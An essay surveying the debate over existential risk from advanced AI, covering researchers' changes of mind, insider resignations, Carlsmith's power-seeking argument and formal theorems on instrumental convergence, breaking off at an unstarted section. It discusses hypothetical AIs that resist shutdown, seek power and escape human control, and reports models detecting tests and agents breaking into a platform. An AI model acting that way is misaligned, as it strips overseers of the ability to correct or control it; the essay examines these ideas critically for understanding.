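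Yudkowsky described his change of view in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. As a precaution, he had begun to consider what would happen if human values depended on how human minds are built, so that a machine would have no reason to share them. The more he worked on this possibility, the more it seemed to be true. He concluded in the early 2000s that the AI he had planned might well have killed everyone, and that nobody would have stopped him from building it. The institute stopped rushing to build AI and turned to the theory of how to make it safe. By 2025 he and Nate Soares were arguing that nobody should build superintelligence at all.

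He changed his mind because he dropped the philosophical assumption that great intelligence brings good goals with it, not because of anything a machine had done. His new view is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. An argument like this can be right decades before the machines exist, but he had no experience to check it against, and a few years earlier he had been just as sure of the opposite conclusion.

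Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to a similar worry from inside the field. He co-wrote the textbook from which a generation of students learned AI. Its first edition, in 1995, had a few pages on what would happen if the field succeeded, but he made the question central to his work only in the 2010s. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compared his colleagues' attitude to humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an email from a superior alien civilisation that says it will arrive in 30 to 50 years.

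Russell objected to how the field, his own textbook included, had defined success. Under that definition, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will be incomplete, and a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing it. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let somebody switch it off, because the attempt suggests it was about to do something they would dislike. Russell founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on such machines, and by 2025 he was also leading an international association for safe and ethical AI. He agrees with much of Yudkowsky's argument but expects a different kind of machine to solve the problem.

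David Krueger chose his career because of the argument that AI could take over. He had come across it online as a student and found it fairly persuasive, but he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Late in 2012 he took Geoffrey Hinton's free online course on neural networks. Hinton's group had just won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the course included a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it contained plausible new words. Krueger cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decided to join a deep learning group.

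When Krueger arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013, he expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry about AI, were looking forward to it replacing humanity, or had not thought about the question. A few were looking forward to it, but most had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would come after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he argued about the risk with the whole group in an email thread that got 66 replies. Eleven were from Yoshua Bengio, then one of his supervisors, who thought the fears came from reading too much science fiction. Krueger also remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent.

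The story supports a common complaint among pessimists that experts at the time dismissed the argument without examining it. But it is one man's account of one laboratory, and AI programs in 2013 could barely label photographs, so researchers had some excuse for not thinking about superintelligence. Krueger kept arguing for ten years, and in 2023 he initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Hinton and Bengio signed.

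### Surprise at what the machines could do

Bengio did not adopt this view until 2023. He explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and followed its reasoning, but still thought AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and it would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. Rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons seemed enough for the time being.

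When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its successes impressed him more. The program had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 was better still, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had written papers on the ingredients that neural networks lacked for deliberate reasoning, but these systems seemed to produce something very like reasoning without them. He lowered his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

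He signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. ChatGPT had changed his view of how soon the danger could arrive, but he had known the argument for the danger for years.

Hinton changed his mind for a more specific reason. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but in early 2023 he came to suspect that they were a better kind of intelligence. He gave this explanation that May, just after leaving Google, and Brown reports it in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

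A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. Its owners can copy these numbers onto a thousand machines, and all the copies will behave identically. Each copy can then study different material, and the machines can pool the resulting changes to the numbers. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said. Brains cannot do this because no two are wired alike, so the connection strengths from one would be useless in another. A physicist has to explain quantum mechanics in words, and each student has to learn it slowly.

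Bengio, who found this reasoning persuasive, gives the speed of human speech as 39 bits per second. At that speed, a person would need about 13,000 years to recite the connection strengths of a network with a trillion connections, each strength stored in 16 bits. Computers in a data centre can exchange them in minutes. Much of this information is redundant, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, which would still be enormous.

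Hinton's argument is strong on how fast digital systems can accumulate knowledge, but it has no bearing on whether they would use that knowledge against people. On that question, he relied on a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system that can set its own subgoals will soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and gave his age as part of the reason. He did not think the company had done anything wrong. He had no solution, and thought that stopping AI development might be rational but was unlikely because companies and countries were competing.

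Bengio attributes part of his own delay to psychology. People want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. A researcher who accepts the danger has to ask whether their career has contributed to something terrible, and it is less painful to dismiss the thought or settle for a reassuring argument. He describes himself as "somehow looking the other way". Looking away became harder partly because of his love for a grandson, then 20 months old. On some days he wished he could return to his state of mind before 2023. He thinks that such biases affect both camps, including his own, and that people who are certain of doom are no more scientific than those who mock the risk as science fiction.

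This explanation is plausible for Bengio himself, and it fits the years that passed between his reading Russell and acting on what he read. It explains other people's scepticism less well. Bengio's earlier reasons for doubt, especially his belief that advanced AI was a long way off, were ordinary arguments, and someone who still accepts them isn't necessarily in denial. Love for a grandchild can also distort a person's judgement by making them too fearful.

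Others have told Bengio's story more dramatically than he has. The BBC reported in a 2023 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies ever saying so. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes him as saying that he "regretted his life's work". Bengio himself says he was asking whether the direction of his research still matched his values.

Both men have since found some grounds for hope. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Developers could use it to guard an ordinary AI agent. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that this research had made him more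 optimistic "by a big margin". For this to work, the Scientist AI would have to assess the agent's plans accurately, which gets harder as agents improve, and companies would have to agree to use it.

Hinton's hope is vaguer. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people would not be able to keep smarter machines submissive and should instead try to give them something like a mother's instinct. He said a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically, so the proposal restates the alignment problem more than it solves it. His estimate of the danger has not changed much. In September 2026, according to Zeteo, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction was reasonable.

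### Taking part because of the danger

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was worried about AI before he worked on it, but he had doubts about the people already working on the problem. In October 2013, while he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he took part in a long conversation about MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky. MIRI's (2014) summary describes the guests as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do good. The full transcript (MIRI, 2013) opens with Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another how bad they thought MIRI's strategy was.

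By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI. In a podcast interview that July, which Alexander quotes, he described a safety team of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He already feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. People who had quit OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

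The argument for such a company is that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not careful people take part. On this view, safety researchers need access to the most capable systems, because weaker ones may not show the same problems. A leading company can also influence its rivals' habits and the laws that governments write. If careful people stay out, only less careful people will have that access and influence. It is therefore better for careful people to take part, even though doing so is dangerous.

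This has persuaded people with high estimates of the risk. Joe Carlsmith, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In a post about the move, Carlsmith discussed at length whether people concerned with safety should work at such companies.

The first step is the weak point, because the race is not a fixed background to the careful company's decision if the company's own work makes everyone go faster. A forum post, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, makes this objection using Amodei's record. At OpenAI he helped lead the work on the GPT models, whose success persuaded other companies that larger models were worth the money. The post concedes that he did not do this alone. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling, and several other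 managers never committed themselves to safety work. But it argues that all of them together accelerated development.

Amodei's defenders can answer that Google had invented the transformer and would soon have built such models anyway, though nobody can test this. Another problem is that every company can use the same reasoning. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three will race, each thinking it is making the world safer, and at least two of them will be wrong about being the most careful.

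Amodei has not become less worried. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". A year later, when an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, he said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He called for companies to slow down together, while Anthropic continued to develop AI.

### Resignations and replies

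Daniel Kokotajlo was already known for his forecasts of AI progress when he joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022. He resigned in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. According to Alexander, he refused to sign a clause forbidding him to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists reported on it, and he kept his shares.

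That June Kokotajlo joined other current and former employees in an open letter. According to PBS News Hour's *Current, former employees call for OpenAI transparency*, the signatories complained of undue risk and too little oversight, and called for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo also told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it.

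The lapse is good evidence that commercial pressure can override a safety procedure, but it gives little support to Kokotajlo's p(doom), which Alexander gives as about 80%. Kokotajlo bases that estimate on forecasts of how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to align. He set out one version of these forecasts in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario he published with several colleagues in 2025.

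Jacob Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in seven posts and said he was leaving the industry. By paddo's count, 169 million people had viewed the posts within five days, though that number probably counts views, not different people. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at the two companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake.

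Coxon wrote that he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private, and had seen them choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that models now detect when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

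He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His charge against Anthropic is therefore mostly a prediction, and he had worked there for only four months.

Coxon's largest claims were also predictions. He expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power, and thought that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary to prevent a global race. He was still optimistic about cooperation. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he thought this had made an agreement between American companies to slow down more likely. He told CNN that he was scared of AI improving itself, not of what the models could already do. Mills nevertheless concludes that he is one of several insiders warning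 that "what they saw" could end humanity. Coxon had seen frightened colleagues, a race, and models that recognised tests, and he inferred from these that humanity could end.

Within about two days, several people who worked, or had recently worked, at the same companies responded. Zeteo reprints most of their posts. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) covers the posts by Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic.

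| Person | What they reported | What they predicted or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | People there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone; the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | More than a 10% chance within ten years |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | More senior employees are more concerned; researchers can only "nudge" models towards better behaviour | No probability |
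| Anna Wang, Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's concern is common among Wang's peers | No viable scientific plan exists for self-improving AI |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Finds the current pace "frankly terrifying" | Humanity will need luck; no probability for extinction |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | He and colleagues are scared, and this is not marketing | Would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |
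| Alex Turner, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone; his job was to work out how to stop it | No probability |

The replies leave little doubt that people inside these companies hold the belief and talk about it, but they don't show how many. People who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post, and four of the six were at Anthropic, which attracts staff who worry about this. Nolan mentions a broader sign of concern, a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development, though someone could sign it without expecting extinction.

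The predictions are less precise than they look. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away. Hubinger said Coxon was correct but was speaking of the next ten years. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and his post did not explain how he arrived at it. The statements about the current state of alignment research carry more weight, because Hubinger and Marks are paid to find out how to align AI systems and would be among the first to know if a reliable method existed. Both wrote that nobody has one for the systems they expect.

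### Others saw the same progress

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had nearly the same career. He worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s, and he watched the same models improve. He had long held that language models don't understand the physical world and cannot reach human-level intelligence without a different design, so ChatGPT did not convince him that such intelligence was near. Bengio gave up a related view about missing ingredients, but LeCun kept his. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and now runs a company, which Alexander values at $3 billion, that is trying to build the alternative. He also has separate reasons for thinking that people could control machines with human-level intelligence.

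AI's progress since 2023 has supported Bengio's view of what the models can do, which makes human-level AI look closer. But he and LeCun disagree just as much about control, and this progress doesn't settle whether LeCun is right about that.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for 25 years that neural networks alone will never be enough. In 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance in AI since large language models, according to the newsletter *AI Skeptic Gary Marcus Endorses Claude Code as Its Cache Costs Jump*. His praise is consistent with his thesis because Claude Code combines a neural network with a lot of conventional software.

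Marcus doubts the technology but has never been relaxed about it. He signed the pause letter in 2023 and asked the US Senate for a new regulatory agency. In 2026 he called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Newport endorsed the boycott in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and suggested that Congress might act next. He is scathing about the insiders' talk of extinction, but he compares giving AI agents hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. Both writers want the companies restrained because their products are unreliable and already dangerous, a reason that doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

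Documented moves away from pessimism are harder to find. The clearest partial case is Alex Turner, whose reply to Coxon appears in the table. As a doctoral student, he led the work on a well-known mathematical result showing that, under certain conditions, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. Pessimists cited it as support for instrumental convergence. Turner later said it had little to do with how developers train AI systems, and in 2024 he published an essay called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He still thought people might deliberately build dangerous agents or misuse AI to seize power. His 2026 post is consistent with this. He confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, but did not say how likely he thought that was.

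### A selected sample

Journalists have more reason to report that an inventor has come to fear his invention than that a professor who was unworried in 2015 is still unworried today. Some people must also have become less afraid without announcing it. A list of famous converts would therefore lean towards pessimism even if as many researchers had become less worried as had become more worried.

The three Turing Award winners are a slightly better sample, because the prize committee chose them for their work on neural networks before two of them became pessimists. Two out of three is a striking proportion of a very small sample, and the three did not make up their minds separately. Bengio cites a talk by Hinton in his account of changing his mind. Bengio had also spent years hearing the argument from Krueger, who had entered the field because of Hinton's course. Coxon and most of the people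 who answered him had worked in the same few buildings. When people have influenced one another this much, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

Memory is also a problem, because most of these accounts date from after the researchers changed their minds, and people easily remember their past as more orderly than it was. Records from the time are more reliable. The 2013 transcript shows that Amodei was discussing the risk long before he had an AI company to promote. The Montreal emails show that Bengio knew the argument when he was still a sceptic, but neither record can show whether the argument is correct.

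Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would follow a fixed group of researchers for years and record every change of mind in either direction. The AI Impacts surveys come closest, though each round had its own set of respondents. The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome had not risen by late 2023, several months after Hinton and Bengio went public, so the typical researcher had not become more worried along with them. That may have changed since. Alexander reports that more than half of the respondents in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. This is a clear rise only if they were answering the general question rather than the one about losing control.

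## Would advanced AI seek power? The argument about goals

Joe Carlsmith based his estimate of the risk on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. He splits his argument into six premises and gives each its own probability, so that critics can say which premise they reject.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. In the table, these systems are "strategic agents". Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and the argument covers the years up to 2070.

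| Premise | Probability | Running product | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build strategic agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower than expected |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised programs may do the same work |
| Agents that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
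| Some agents in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the failures and correct them |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

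The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%.

The two premises at 40% leave the most room for disagreement. Doubling both raises the total to 21%, and lowering both to 10% reduces it to 0.3%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader in late 2026 might treat the first two premises as already true, which alone would raise the total to 10%.

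### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of required steps makes the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or safety. If a disaster requires six things to happen and each is 90% likely, the chance of disaster is only 53%. But someone could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe. If each of those is 90% likely, the chance of safety is 53% and the chance of disaster is 47%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reviewer, Eli, complained that Carlsmith had asked how we might avoid a catastrophe when he should have asked how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Eli thought this framing biased people towards low estimates.

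People also hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. And they find it hard to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. If AI agents had already done a trillion dollars of damage, attempts to control them would presumably have gone badly, and further failure would be more likely than it seems now. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

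A person who estimates the chance of an AI takeover directly may put it too high, because they picture one vivid story and forget how many things it requires. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that refusing to split up a claim can hide the number of steps in it. As a check, he wrote a version of his argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to make his numbers consistent. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

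### Can a very intelligent machine have any goal?

Bostrom argues that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, developers can't make an AI safe just by making it smarter. That would work if intelligence brought good goals with it, as the young Yudkowsky believed.

Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he did not think the thesis depended on a particular theory of ethics. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except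 that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. Carlsmith gives the simpler example of a chess variant in which the aim is to lose. A program that plays it will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the pessimists use "intelligence" in two senses. When pessimists say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence like ours, but much more of it. When they say that intelligence can serve any goal, they mean only skill at finding the means to a given end. A general intelligence can ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, as people do. A system with only the second kind of intelligence, such as a chess program, can't do this, but it also isn't a threat because it considers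 only the board.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. For the pessimists' scenario to work, the program must be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it must never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that can reason about being turned off would not also question its goal.

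This is a good objection to any story in which a machine understands everything except morality, but it does not show that the machine would change its goal. People judge one goal by other things they care about, and a machine that cares only about winning has nothing else to judge by. It might understand that stabbing people hurts them, as a torturer does, without treating that as a reason to stop. Müller and Cannon answer that anyone who relies on this gap between moral insight and moral motivation has to defend it. That is fair, but relying on moral insight to keep us safe also requires showing that the insight would motivate the machine. Moral reflection might also lead a machine to conclusions that are bad for us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate this view. They also admit that they could be wrong,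 and think the risk is worth investigating.

The pessimists' case is weaker on whether hostile goals are likely than on whether they are possible. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that they show such goals are possible in principle and then write as if this made them probable. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and then train them to be helpful, so they are not picking the models' goals at random.

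In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tested a well-known example of Stuart Russell's, in which a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This makes it less plausible that an advanced AI would fail to understand what people meant. But it is weak evidence about how a model will behave as an agent, when nobody points out the moral problem and ignoring it would help with the task.

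Carlsmith's argument requires only that an AI's goals be somewhat wrong and that developers fail to notice, not that the goals be random. Thorstad accepts that this happens. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys as well. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. But most such errors would be harmless. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. A wrong goal threatens humanity only if the agent seeks a great deal of power to achieve it.

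### Is power useful for almost any goal?

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, summarizes Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would by default have incentives to acquire things like computing power, so even a harmless goal could have harmful side effects. Omohundro called these incentives "basic AI drives". Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most adults, for example, file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, not because they have an urge to fill in tax forms.

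Bostrom listed five convergent goals: staying in existence, keeping one's current final goals, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He also noted exceptions. For example, an agent might change its final goals if other agents could inspect them, so that it could make promises they would trust.

Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the others, yet both teams, despite their opposite goals, learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps they had no use for, so that the seekers couldn't climb over their walls. But OpenAI did nothing to discourage this behaviour, and seems to have designed the game to see whether it would appear.

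An agent might not seek power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Few people who do seek power want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost its own, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

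Carlsmith answers that people's restraint depends heavily on how much they would have to sacrifice. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A superintelligence might find power that easy to get. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is suspicious of this step. What counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so anyone who says that a superintelligence would sacrifice little to gain power is already assuming something about its goals. If its only goal is to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, taking over the world first would be foolish, because that would delay the milk.

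### What the theorems prove

Alex Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. They defined the power of a state as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

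Here $R$ is a reward function, which represents a goal, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$. $V^*_R$ is the total reward a perfect planner with this goal can collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

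Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer for "most" goals. Here "most" means that if any goal's rewards are swapped among the states in every possible way, the state with more options is better for at least as many of the resulting goals as the other state is. Under some further conditions, moving towards more options also tends to be the best plan. An agent that people have switched off stays in one state for ever, so avoiding shutdown is better for most goals.

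Suppose, for example, that an agent can stop, which leads to outcome A, or continue, which lets it choose between B, C and D. Its goal gives the four outcomes scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and all 24 orders are equally likely. Stopping is best only in the 6 orders that give A the top score. For the other 18, or 75% of goals, the agent does better by continuing.

Now suppose that people may catch an agent that continues, leaving it with a score of 0. If the risk is 50%, an agent that continues in pursuit of an outcome worth 3 can expect an average score of 1.5. It will continue if A is worth 0 or 1 and stop if A is worth 2. An agent for which A is worth 3 will stop in any case, so continuing is now best for only half of the goals. If the risk is 70%, the expected score falls to 0.9, and continuing is best for only a quarter of the goals. The goals also need not be random. If training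 made A the favourite outcome of 95% of agents, those agents would stop even if continuing were perfectly safe.

The result also depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If stopping let the agent in the example choose among ten such states, there would be 13 outcomes in all, and one of the ten would score highest under a random goal 77% of the time. Stopping would then be the best choice under most goals. Thorstad argues that if agents really would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sensible agent would instead see that all ten states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, including whether it will resist shutdown.

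Turner's later doubts about the theorem have a basis in his own papers. His *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) limits the prediction to trained systems "insofar as" they optimise the reward that their developers used in training. They may not, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards in the past, which could produce a set of habits without any plan to collect as much reward as possible in new situations. The 2019 paper's appendix also shows that a perfect planner with a random goal is not always more likely to choose the move that leads to more power. In one case, it is no more likely to move to a state with a power of 3/4 than to one with a power of 2/3.

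*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result to many decision-makers that are not perfect planners, as long as changing a setting can redirect their choices towards different outcomes. This answers critics who say that no real AI plans perfectly, but not those who say that developers don't choose the settings at random.

Gallow asked what a superintelligence would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. Gallow found that when it has more options, or a series of choices, it leans towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. Only the tendency to preserve its desires is on Bostrom's list.

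An agent that wants more choices does not necessarily want to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and gets the same offer again each time it survives. Only one of its possible plans starts with the safe option, and all the others start with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow adds that a more likely choice can still be very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

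Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer more of it, on several measures of power. But he also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome mainly wants to be able to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the few outcomes it likes more likely. If we don't know which kind of agent we face, we may be unable to say which option it would find more useful.

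This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most goals would give an agent reason to want such power, unless it expects to do well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for such power, the thesis predicts much less. Tarsney's result helps explain the dispute between Carlsmith and Gallow. We cannot predict that an agent will seek power just because it has goals, but the prediction becomes more reasonable as success becomes easier. In the example of stopping or continuing, the agent's choice often depended on the risk of getting caught, and a very capable agent would face less risk.

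### The objection about a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker think the pessimists are projecting human ambition onto machines. Humans want to dominate one another, they argue, because evolution often rewarded those who did, and AI has no such history. LeCun made this case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. In 2018 Pinker wrote, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and he gave women as an example of an advanced intelligence without this defect. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, rejected a cruder version of the fear in an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up.

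Kaplan is right about that story, but Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on resentment, consciousness or love of power. The hide-and-seek agents took ramps because ramps affected who won, not because they had an ambition to own them. Pinker's example also does little to rebut the argument, since most women, like most men, would cross the street for the billion-dollar cheque.

A better version of the objection is that evolution often selected for power-seeking, whereas developers can train AI against it. This is one reason Carlsmith gave only a 40% probability to the premise that safe agents will be much harder to build. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. If its training has also taught it never to consider plans for resisting the engineers who come to fix it, it would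 be faulty but not dangerous to humanity. But he worries that such an agent would know enough to see that resistance would serve its goal, and would have to overlook this every time, which he calls "a delicate dance". People manage something similar with help from consciences, laws and rivals of roughly equal strength, but a very capable AI might have none of these.

### What recent AI agents add

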